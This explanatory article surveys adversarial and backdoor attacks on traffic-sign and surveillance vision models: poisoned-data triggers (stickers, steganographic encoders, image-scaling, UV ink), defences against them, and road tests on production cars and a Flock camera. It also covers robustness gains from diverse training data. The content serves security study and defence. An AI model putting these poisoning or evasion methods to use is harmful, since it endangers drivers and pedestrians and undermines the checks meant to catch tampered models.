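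Researchers tested three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The tampered detectors classified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered detector, so a buyer who checked only the average might not notice the tampering. In one case, checking accuracy for each type of sign could have revealed it, because accuracy on real speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign with a sticker on it, and the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

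Many developers take a model that someone else has trained and retrain part of it for their own task. Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor would survive this by retraining a tampered American detector on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% without the sticker and 61.6% with it. The paper highlights a larger drop of about 25 percentage points, but that comes from a version in which the team amplified the backdoor's signals twentyfold, which also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

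#### Triggers that a network writes

A sticker is easy to spot in a training set. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) hid text in the images instead. Networks had trouble learning to respond to short texts. They learned longer ones more easily, but those were less well hidden.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to hide a short string in an image. This network, the encoder, takes an image and a string, such as the name of the attacker's chosen label, and produces a nearly identical image. The researchers train it together with a decoder, which learns to recover the string, so the encoder learns to keep the string readable while changing the image's appearance as little as possible. It writes the same string as a different faint pattern in every image. The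 attacker runs part of a classifier's training set through the encoder and gives those images the chosen label. The classifier is not given the string or the decoder, but when it trains on this data it learns to connect the encoder's patterns with that label.

With 10% of the training images poisoned, the model gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of test photographs that carried the hidden string. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for a model trained without poisoned images. Poisoning 2% of the images was enough to raise the attack's success rate above 95%.

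The largest change to any pixel value was typically about 83 of 255 brightness levels, ten times the usual limit for adversarial examples, so "invisible" is a generous description. Li and colleagues say the images still look natural, which is plausible if the large changes are few or fall in busy parts of the picture.

A reviewer can still spot such an attack from the labels, because a dog would be marked as something else. Resizing can hide this mismatch. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) studies training images whose hidden content appears only after shrinking. A reviewer sees a sheep correctly labelled "sheep", but the model trains on the shrunken image, which shows a wolf with the same label.

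In other attacks, the labels are correct. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) added a tiny red patch to some of the frames in which a recorded driver pressed the accelerator. A model trained to copy the driver then accelerated almost every time the patch appeared, although the attacker had altered only 2.31% of the data.

#### Triggers on the road

A trigger that works in a digital image may fail when photographed. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that fixed triggers became much less effective when their position or appearance differed from those in the training images. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) describes how attackers address this by varying the trigger during training, much as expectation over transformation does for printed perturbations.

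Objects and shapes work better than faint patterns as triggers in the physical world. In *Just Rotate it* (2022), the trigger was the angle of the sign. Photographs of a real, tilted stop sign worked about as well as digitally rotated images, except at the smallest angle, where the success rate dropped by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points. In *FIGhost* (2025), Yuan, Xu and colleagues used fluorescent ink that shows up only under ultraviolet light, so the attacker can choose when to activate the trigger. They assume the attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model for others to download. In their comparison of earlier work, they rate steganographic triggers as infeasible on real roads.

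Newer attacks target systems that do more than read signs. *BadDreamer* (2026) tampers with a world model, which predicts how a street scene will develop so that other software can plan a path. Poisoned examples trained the model to leave a delivery rider with a certain colour of helmet out of its predictions. This worked in 92.5% of cases, and in 86.2% the error carried through to the planned path. The backdoor was also triggered 24.6% of the time by a similar rider in different clothes and 31.4% of the time by a bicycle in the trigger colour. These false activations give a tester some chance of finding the fault by accident.

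Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a more precise backdoor. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a tampered driving model beat the original on most normal measures. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is an interaction between ordinary objects, such as a person holding up an umbrella. The attack's success levelled off once about 0.9% of the training images contained the trigger.

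### Searching for a backdoor

Defenders can inspect the data, the trained model or each incoming image. Most of the older methods assume that the trigger looks the same in every image. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that makes the model give every image the same label. STRIP blends an incoming image with several others and flags it if the label never changes, since a strong trigger would still determine the label after blending. Pruning removes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them.

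All three defenses did worse against the encoder's patterns, which differ from image to image. When Li and colleagues pruned 20% of the units in one layer, the sticker attack lost most of its effect, but their own attack still worked more than 95% of the time. Spectral Signatures, which looks for training images with unusual internal representations, gave high scores to clean images instead.

Their explanation may not hold for every kind of image. In their tests, a pattern made for one photograph worked on another only 23.3% of the time for general photographs but 98.1% of the time for faces. The face triggers were therefore nearly interchangeable, and a better search might find them.

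Another option is to retrain the model on clean images. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) tested several versions of this on a classifier for 43 kinds of German road signs. After one version, the attack from Li's team still succeeded 90.1% of the time when 5% of the training images were poisoned and 61.2% when 0.5% were. The paper's own attack became harder to remove as the poisoned share fell, and its success rate rose from 74.8% to 84.1%. At the lowest poisoning rate, a stronger version of retraining cut the older attacks' success rates to about 21% or less, but the new attack still worked 71.3% of the time, so using only a little suspect data doesn't guarantee safety.

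Re-encoding an image, for instance as a JPEG, scrambles messages hidden in the last bits because the compression rounds values off. It is less likely to remove the encoder's patterns. Li's team based the encoder on StegaStamp, which hides links in photographs so that a phone can read them from a print.

### How hidden data differs from a gradient perturbation

People may overlook any of these changes, but the changes work in different ways and call for different defences:

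| Method | What produces the wrong answer | Model altered beforehand? | Survives printing and a camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the last bits | Nothing, unless the model has learned to respond to it | Yes, for any effect | No |
| Resizing attack | The software that shrinks the image | No | Very unlikely |
| Gradient perturbation | The weights of a normally trained model | No | Usually only if designed for many views |
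| String hidden by an encoder | A link learned from tampered data | Yes | Possibly, but Li's team tested only files |
| Sticker or object as trigger | A link learned from tampered data | Yes | Yes |

An attacker at the roadside can use a gradient perturbation designed for printing, or a physical trigger if someone has already tampered with the model. To use resizing attacks or last-bit messages, an attacker needs access to the image file, so these are a greater concern for online services, medical archives and training sets than for a camera pointed at a street.

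Making a model robust to small perturbations would not stop resizing attacks or backdoors. A resizing attack can give the model a perfect picture of the wrong object, so the model can identify that object correctly and still be wrong about the original image. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial examples are solved, because neural networks are meant to recognise features and treat them specially. Resizing is easier to fix because it takes a few lines of well-understood arithmetic that engineers can analyse completely. Nobody can yet analyse a network's weights that way, so a developer who can't trace where a model and its data came from has no reliable test for backdoors.

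## Do these attacks work on vehicles and cameras in use?

Most of the attacks described so far worked on models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. Cars on sale are harder targets, because manufacturers keep their models secret and other software sits between the model and the driver's display. When Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks on four recent cars, nearly all attempts failed. But two versions of the attacks fooled one of the cars every time, and other researchers have fooled particular products.

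An early road test of adversarial signs was not very informative. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), researchers attached printed stop signs, some of them adversarial, to a real one and drove towards it with a camera. The detector rarely misread the altered signs, but in one of the paper's examples it found neither altered nor unaltered signs from 1.5 metres away. Results on altered signs don't show much if the detector also misses ordinary ones.

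### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

Wang's team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, so the paper lists five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which is a decoy. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, so the team had five functions to attack.

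Wang's team chose hiding attacks, which make sign recognition useless if they work, and picked the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were the sticker method of Eykholt's group, adapted for detectors, SIB, from 2019, and FTE, from 2022. None had public code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original researchers. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt attacks had success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the papers. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

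The team designed each attack on two publicly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars' own models. The three methods, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations.

They tested the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. Each run began beyond the distance at which the car normally detected the sign, about 50 metres away, and the car approached at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. The team ran each combination three times. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to see it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

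| Method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The original papers measured success by a model's output, while the last column measures it for the whole vehicle system. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but neither method hid the speed limit sign from that car. The method with the best transfer record fooled no cars, although its inventors had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle, while the method with the worst record fooled one. Each successful method failed in every run against the same function when it was designed on the other stand-in detector.

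An attacker therefore can't tell from laboratory results which attack will work on which car, but anyone who can borrow a car of the right model can find out by testing. The team took a little over two hours to test all the signs on one car, so the 6.67% average understates what a patient attacker could do to the one vulnerable car. The team reported the weakness to that car's manufacturer.

With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. A few of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work, but the 84 failed runs make it unlikely that many are.

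The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the team added up the sales of all five brands, including the one it didn't test, and assumed that every model of a brand reads signs the same way. If Toyota is the untested brand, the other four account for only about 19%.

### How sign memory changes the odds

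Three of the four cars had a lasting memory for signs, while the fourth had lost a hidden sign by the first check, at 20 seconds. Wang and colleagues worked out how this memory affects an attacker's chances of success.

Suppose a car can detect a sign from $d$ metres away, travels at $v$ metres per second and needs to see the sign for $t$ seconds to store it. The car covers $vt$ metres in that time, so the approach contains

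$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

segments, each of which gives the car one chance to store the sign. Let $h_j$ be the probability that a hiding attack works in segment $j$. The attack has to work in every segment, so its probability of success over the whole approach is the product

$$H = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j.$$

An appearing attack that works in segment $j$ with probability $a_j$ fails overall only if it fails in every segment, which gives

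$$A = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1-a_j).$$

If an approach has five segments and an attack has a 50% chance of working in each, a hiding attack succeeds in $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, of approaches, and an appearing attack succeeds in 96.9%. If the chance in each segment is 90%, the hiding attack succeeds in 59% of approaches and the appearing attack in 99.999%. To succeed in 90% of approaches, a hiding attack has to work 98% of the time in each segment, while an appearing attack has to work 37% of the time.

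If both attacks have the same chance of success in each segment of the approach, hiding a sign is at least as hard as making a false one appear, because hiding has to work in every segment and a false sign only has to appear in one. A defence may therefore defeat a hiding attack by revealing the sign for just a second, but it has to work throughout the approach to stop a false sign.

An attack's average success rate over many images doesn't show when during the approach it works. If an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, its average is 50%. A hiding attack with that record would always fail on a car that remembers what it detected earlier, while an appearing attack would always succeed.

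#### From 56.8% to 6.6%

Wang's team applied the formulas to real measurements by printing the attacks, filming them outdoors and recording how often each one worked in 5-metre bands. These are the results for the method of Eykholt's group, with full knowledge of the detector:

| Distance from the sign | Frames in which the attack hid the stop sign |
|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% |
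| 15–20 m | 65.4% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% |
| Average | 56.8% |
| Whole approach, by the formula | 6.6% |

The attack hid the sign almost perfectly from far away, but between 5 and 10 metres the detector found it in nine frames out of ten. Counting whole approaches instead of frames lowered FTE's success rate from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB's rate fell by a smaller proportion, from 87.1% to 45.1%.

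The 6.6% is an average. Outsiders don't know how long a car needs to see a sign, so the team averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to one second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. With the measurements from the table, the formula gives about 20% for a car that is going 35 mph and needs a full second, but only about 2% at 30 mph and half a second. The true figure for any one car could be several times higher or lower than 6.6%.

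The team also tried the attacks on six detectors that had not been used to design them. On average, the attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames, which the formula converts to 12.6% of approaches. FTE hid the sign in only 35.7% of frames on these detectors, though its own paper reported a transfer rate of 89.8%, so a reported transfer rate depends heavily on which models researchers target.

Appearing attacks also look stronger when success is measured over a whole approach instead of per frame. With full knowledge of the detector, SIB's hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as its appearing attack, but over a whole approach the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On the six unfamiliar detectors, the figures were 64.2% and 12.4%. Some refinements in the literature make little difference by this measure. One design for false signs raised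 the success rate per frame by more than 20 percentage points, but only raised success over the whole approach from 98.2% to 100%.

#### How much does memory explain?

Wang's team suggests that memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so badly on real cars. The results on individual cars don't fit this explanation well. The one car without lasting memory resisted all six combinations the team tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. Many of the attacks may have failed because the cars' secret models differ from the stand-ins.

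The low test speed may also have made hiding attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to store it. At 5 mph, the approach contains about 13 segments, but at 30 mph it contains just over two. By the formula, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment would succeed in 24% of approaches at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. Some attacks that failed on the roof might therefore work on a street. The team had little choice about the speed, because testing at 30 mph on a car-park roof would have been dangerous.

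The formulas also treat the segments as independent, but the same sticker in the same light is likely to either work in two neighbouring segments or fail in both. This makes hiding attacks easier than the formulas predict and appearing attacks harder. If an attack always worked in every segment or in none, memory would make no difference to either kind of attack.

Wang's team tried only hiding attacks on the cars, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Appearing attacks should be the greater concern for a car with memory, but researchers have tested them far less on production vehicles. The team lists one earlier study that used a single Tesla, and Ma's team later reported success against two cars.

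An attack that changes one sign into another falls somewhere in between, depending on how the car updates its stored reading. If a new reading replaces the stored one, the attack only has to make the car misread the speed limit at the end of its approach. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work from far away. Nobody has published measurements of which rule commercial cars follow.

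### An altered speed limit on older Teslas

The best-known test of that kind is an older one by the security company McAfee. Its *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an 18-month project on the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas. The researchers designed stickers that made their own classifier, connected to a webcam, misread a 35 mph sign. When they tested the cars on a 35 mph sign with stickers, the Mobileye camera read it as 85 mph.

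They then removed the stickers one by one, and the attack still worked with a single small piece of tape. Fooling the camera did not require the elaborate method they had needed to fool their own classifier. The result is good evidence that this camera read digits poorly, but weaker evidence that gradient-based attacks transfer to cars.

If the driver switched on adaptive cruise control in a particular way just after the camera misread the sign, the system took 85 mph as its target and began to accelerate. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), both cars sped up by 50 mph. In McAfee's own account, however, the driver braked well before the car reached the target speed.

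A Mobileye spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that a person would also read the altered sign as 85. McAfee's researchers wrote that many people who saw the sign didn't realise anyone had altered it. Both statements could be true, because someone could misread the number without noticing the alteration. Neither company reported a test in which drivers read the sign aloud. If Mobileye is right, taping the sign was closer to forging one than to creating an adversarial perturbation.

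Mobileye added that it hadn't designed the camera for autonomous driving, which would also rely on other technology such as crowdsourced maps. Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware. McAfee found no effect on a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera, but called that test very limited. The same article mentions a 2019 demonstration in which stickers on the road surface made a Tesla veer into the wrong lane.

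Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, told Fortune (2020) that the weakness affected the advanced systems behind self-driving cars in general, not just those from Tesla or Mobileye. Wang's later results suggest that although the weakness may be general, an attack that works on one product usually fails on another.

### A patterned car and a police camera

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that read licence plates for American police forces and record a vehicle's make, colour and other visible details. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City, wants to help people avoid this tracking. According to TechSpot, his software generates a pattern, tests it against detection models and adjusts it if they still recognise the object underneath. He said that after about 31 million tests, the software had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors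 he had tried.

In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the YouTube channel Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of these patterns past a Flock camera. Swearingen said the camera recorded the Yaris, but its software didn't classify it as a car. In *An "invisible" car?* (2026), Cluley wrote that such patterns "can successfully prevent" cameras from detecting vehicles, but Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* cautioned that this was a single test.

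Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), a fuller account published in September, reported weaker results. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves a photograph only when confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to lower it below that level. With the pattern covering the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops attributes the difficulty to the camera's use of other cues, such as the wheels and the car's heat.

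This shows that someone could make a Flock camera miss a car, but not how often. The account doesn't include the number of passes with each version of the wrap, and covering the windows changes more about the car than its pattern. The cameras also make many mistakes without an attack, so a single miss is weak evidence that the wrap worked. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that Roseville, California, reported that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. That figure can't serve as a baseline for the Yaris, because reading a plate is harder than noticing a car.

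Swearingen faces the same transfer problem as the researchers who attack cars. He told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*) that beating one model is "a solved problem for me" and that he is now looking for a pattern that works on many. He keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their models on them, which also prevents other researchers from checking his claims.

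Neither Carscoops article includes a response from Flock to the test. The company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, responded to other criticism in NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). He defended the company's transparency and said that cities control how long they keep the data and whom they share it with.

### Has anyone attacked a car for real?

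Researchers carried out the vehicle demonstrations described above on cars they owned, borrowed or rented. Neither McAfee nor Wang's team describes anyone using an adversarial perturbation to harm people on a public road. In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* that theories about why anyone would attack traffic signs this way were "not empirically backed-up". McAfee had called its work "highly academic at this time".

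The lack of documented cases doesn't prove there have been none. A misreading caused by a sticker on a sign looks much like one caused by glare, and an investigator may have no image from the car's camera. An attack with infrared light leaves no trace on the sign. But if such attacks were common and caused crashes, someone would probably have noticed a pattern by now.

One obstacle may be the skill these attacks require. Hamon and Junklewitz tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for designing stickers, with full knowledge of the target classifier. In digital tests, their version succeeded in 75.4% of simulated views, close to the 77.5% they got from the original code. With a different set of simulated views, the success rate fell to 55.0%. It was 7% when they combined a slight rotation of the sticker with changes in its colour and in the brightness, saturation and perspective of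 the image.

They then printed stickers on ordinary paper and put them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack worked fairly well under different lighting, but a small change in camera angle could make it fail. Despite their expertise in AI and security, they could not reliably produce robust stickers in the limited time they had. They concluded that an attack on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge.

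That investment has probably shrunk since 2023. Swearingen developed his patterns at home in about a year, using AI throughout. He could also test them easily, because anyone can run an open-source detector millions of times. But someone attacking a car still has to obtain the right model of car and drive it past a sign.

People who object to Flock's cameras have mostly used simpler methods that don't require machine learning. NPR found local news reports of vandalism against the cameras in at least 36 states. People had stolen them, sawn them down, driven into them, shot at them and covered them with paint or stickers. NPR's Meg Anderson also met a man in Minnesota who blocks a camera's view with a yellow sign taped to a roof rake.

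### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), at Google and Princeton, had predicted this preference in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argued that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking it over takes no expertise, works in any light and from any angle, and fools every model. Stop signs already get knocked over, sometimes by the wind rather than an attacker.

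Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a car manufacturer should accept a model that reads ordinary signs less well in exchange for resistance to tiny perturbations. Even if nobody ever attacks it, a self-driving car has to respond safely to junctions with missing stop signs and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them.

They also looked for a real product where an attacker would need to make an altered input that people can't distinguish from the original, and found no convincing example. Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past copyright filters, but viewers will accept a cropped picture as long as they can follow the fight. A spammer can write a message from scratch, provided it still carries the advertisement.

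This is a strong objection to much of the research on hiding signs. According to the formulas for cars with memory, hiding a sign is also the hardest effect to achieve with a perturbation, while covering the sign with a bag or destroying it with a hammer works perfectly. The objection is weaker when the attacker benefits from leaving the sign readable to people.

Gilmer's team concedes that a less noticeable attack may go undiscovered for longer and may be easier to deny. A fallen stop sign affects every driver at the junction, so someone is likely to report it. Stickers that look like graffiti may stay up for weeks, and the person who put them there can claim to be an ordinary vandal. The stickers can be visible and still have both advantages, as long as they look unimportant.

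An attacker may also want to harm only machines, or only one company's machines. Hamon and Junklewitz count manufacturers among the possible targets. A missing sign endangers everyone and discredits no particular brand, whereas a sign that only one model misreads could damage that model's reputation. An attacker trying to discredit one manufacturer would therefore benefit from an attack that transfers poorly to other cars. The two stickers that worked for Wang's team, for example, fooled one car's stop-sign function and left the other cars unaffected.

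In most cars on the road today, though, the driver can see the real sign. If the car only displays signs, a successful attack produces a wrong or missing symbol, which the driver can ignore. Even when the false limit reached the cruise control in McAfee's test, the driver braked. An attack that fools only the vision system becomes more dangerous as people stop watching the road, and is most dangerous in a car with no driver.

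Attackers have a more realistic motive for altering licence plates than stop signs. A driver who wants to avoid automated tracking can't remove the plate or put a bag over it without attracting the police. According to Carscoops, the journalist Benn Jordan has shown a clear sticker that leaves a plate readable to people but disrupts plate-reading software, though the article gives no success rate. This attacker has a real constraint in Gilmer and colleagues' terms, because the plate has to keep its content and look normal to a police officer. The wrapped Yaris doesn't meet that constraint, since anyone would notice it.

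False signs are another partial exception, because an attacker can't create a speed limit by knocking over a sign. An attacker could put up a convincing copy of a real sign, which most cars would presumably read correctly, but it would mislead people too, and a driver who knows the road might report it. A poster that looks like street art to people and like a sign to a car avoids that risk, but it takes more work and is less certain to succeed.

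Hamon and Junklewitz say that the assessment would change substantially if an attack could affect a whole fleet of cars at once. A sticker affects only the cars that pass it. To reach a fleet, an attacker would need remote access to the vehicles or to the servers that send out their software, and could then alter the camera images digitally. With that access, changing the driving software directly could be easier than using adversarial perturbations.

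## What does more diverse training data achieve?

More varied training images help a model recognize signs that are foreign, faded or half covered in snow. They help much less against an attacker who can search for an input that the model gets wrong.

### What counts as variety?

For *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zhao, Qi and colleagues merged public datasets and other online sources into TS-1M. It has about 1.27 million images of 454 kinds of sign from Europe, Asia, Africa, the Middle East and the Americas, in sun, rain, fog and darkness. The team also used augmentation, adding copies of existing images that were rotated or resized, changed in brightness or colour, or altered with blur or noise. The changes had to preserve each sign's meaning, because mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into "keep right".

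Simulation can supply signs that are hard to photograph in large numbers. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) presents 500 simulated images of each of 211 German signs, including some introduced only in 2020. A network trained on more than 200 worn signs added scratches, dirt and the marks of old stickers. The simulator then varied the camera angle and lighting, and placed trees that could cast shadows on the sign.

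Diverse training data needs to include examples of the task itself. CLIP was trained on a broad range of web images, but it identified 6.6% of the signs in the TS-1M test set when Zhao's team gave it only the signs' names. After further training on TS-1M, it identified about 95%.

### How does variety change what a model learns?

If a training set contains stop signs only in sunshine, a bright sky predicts "stop" as well as a red octagon does. Adding stop signs in the rain weakens the link with the sky, so the trained model depends more on the octagon. Data augmentation uses software to create this kind of variety.

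Researchers can measure the benefit with ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five strengths each to test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Progress on clean photographs had brought little extra resilience to corruption. The error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with the later ResNet-50, but corruption added about as many errors for both networks.

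Training on the corruptions themselves is a poor solution. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, point out that networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they see, so practice with one kind of blur may not help with another. Their method makes three altered copies of an image $x$, each through a chain $c_i$ of one to three random operations, and blends them with the original:

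$$x' = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and they and $m$ are random. Blending gives a wide range of images while keeping the object recognisable, which a long chain of operations might not. Training also penalises the model for giving different answers to the original and two blended versions:

$$L(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}(p;\,p'_1;\,p'_2)$$

Here $p$, $p'_1$ and $p'_2$ are the probabilities the model gives to each label for the three images. JS is zero when these probabilities are the same for all three images and grows as they diverge, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

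On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, AugMix cut the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5%. AugMix excluded every operation that overlapped with the test corruptions, so the improvement didn't come simply from training on those corruptions.

### How large are the gains?

The clearest evidence that the choice of images matters comes from CLIP. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in a similar way, while CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, asked why. They measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted images beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict:

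$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ is the usual relationship between the two accuracies among ImageNet models.

Fang's team recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained some models with the captions and others with ordinary labels. The two kinds were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP. The team then trained a model on 15 million web photographs, using captions only to find labels by simple word matching. Its accuracy on the shifted test sets averaged 18.8%, compared with 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs. Earlier work had found that randomly shrinking a training set lowers accuracy but not effective robustness.

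Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. Their experiments strongly support the claim that the images matter, but they compared whole datasets and didn't measure diversity itself. A follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), still called the cause an open question.

Some of the apparent robustness may come from training on images similar to those in the test. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that web collections contain blurred, noisy and compressed photographs much like those in ImageNet-C, so they invented six distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Many models did badly on these, but the best matched or outperformed the best human participants. Broad training can therefore help with unfamiliar images, though not reliably.

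#### Signs in unfamiliar places and bad conditions

Zhao's team tested 19 models on TS-1M. For the tests on unfamiliar places, they trained a fresh copy of each model without the target dataset or, where the dataset came from one region, any other images from that region. These are the results for a standard network and for the best model overall:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | CLIP, after training on signs |
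|---|---|---|
| All signs | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Datasets and regions left out of training (average) | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Rare signs (fewer than 40 test images of each) | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |

CLIP's advantage is largest on rare signs, which fits the idea that its broader earlier training helps. But CLIP is also a larger model with a different design, and it may have seen signs from the "left out" regions on the web. The study also has no comparison with the same models trained on one country's signs, so the table can't show how much the variety within TS-1M contributed.

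Sielemann and colleagues compared simulated and real training data more directly. A classifier trained only on their simulated signs correctly identified 98.3% of real German signs, compared with 99.9% for one trained on real photographs. The classifier trained on real photographs correctly identified only 89.4% of the simulated signs. A classifier trained on an older simulation, without the learned wear and dirt, correctly identified only 76.4% of the real signs. Realistic wear and dirt may account for much of the difference between the two simulations' results, although the simulations differ in other ways too.

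Training on more kinds of bad weather doesn't always improve results. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) tested driving scenes and found that real images of rain, snow or night worked best as training for that same condition. Fog was an exception, because models learned more about it from images of snow and rain than from images of fog. With generated images, combining all three synthetic conditions did not give the best results.

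#### Generated signs

Some signs are so rare that driving farther yields few new photographs. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, replaced common signs in real street photographs with generated rare ones, matching the original's angle and lighting. They trained a detector with and without these images and compared the results with simply pasting in pictures of signs. The scores below are for 19 rare signs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that takes both missed signs and false alarms into account:

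| Share of real training images used | Real images only | With pasted signs (better of two methods) | With generated signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.111 | 0.107 |
| 20% | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| 50% | 0.144 | 0.439 | 0.474 |
| 100% | 0.672 | 0.808 | 0.829 |

The paper highlights a 7.4-fold improvement, but that figure comes from the top row, where the detector barely worked before or after. With all the real data, pasting achieved most of the gain. The test contained only 84 rare signs, so the final difference between 0.808 and 0.829 could easily be chance. The generated signs had a clearer lead, 0.825 to 0.702, when each kind of sign counted equally.

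### Why doesn't this stop an attacker?

Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish average-case from worst-case performance. Their benchmark estimates how often a model is right when a corruption $c$ comes from a range $C$ of everyday ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Robust accuracy instead counts an image as correct only if the model withstands the most harmful change within the budget $\varepsilon$:

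$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]\right]$$

A model can do very well on the first measure and score zero on the second, because one harmful perturbation per image is enough.

A rough count shows how unlikely random variation is to produce that perturbation. If each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 image moves up or down by exactly 8 brightness levels, there are $2^{3072}$ possible perturbations, or nearly $10^{925}$, while the largest training sets for vision models contain about $2 \times 10^{10}$ images.

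A model can classify images correctly without having seen them, so the number of possible perturbations matters less than how rarely chance produces a harmful one. In a simple model that adds up 3,072 pixel values with weights of ±0.01, an image might score 0.5 above the level at which the answer changes. A perturbation then changes the answer if at least 76% of its pixel changes push the score down. More than $10^{700}$ perturbations do this, but a random one has less than a 1 in $10^{179}$ chance of doing so. Adding random noise to every image in the largest training set would almost certainly never produce one, while an attacker who knows the weights can produce one in a single step.

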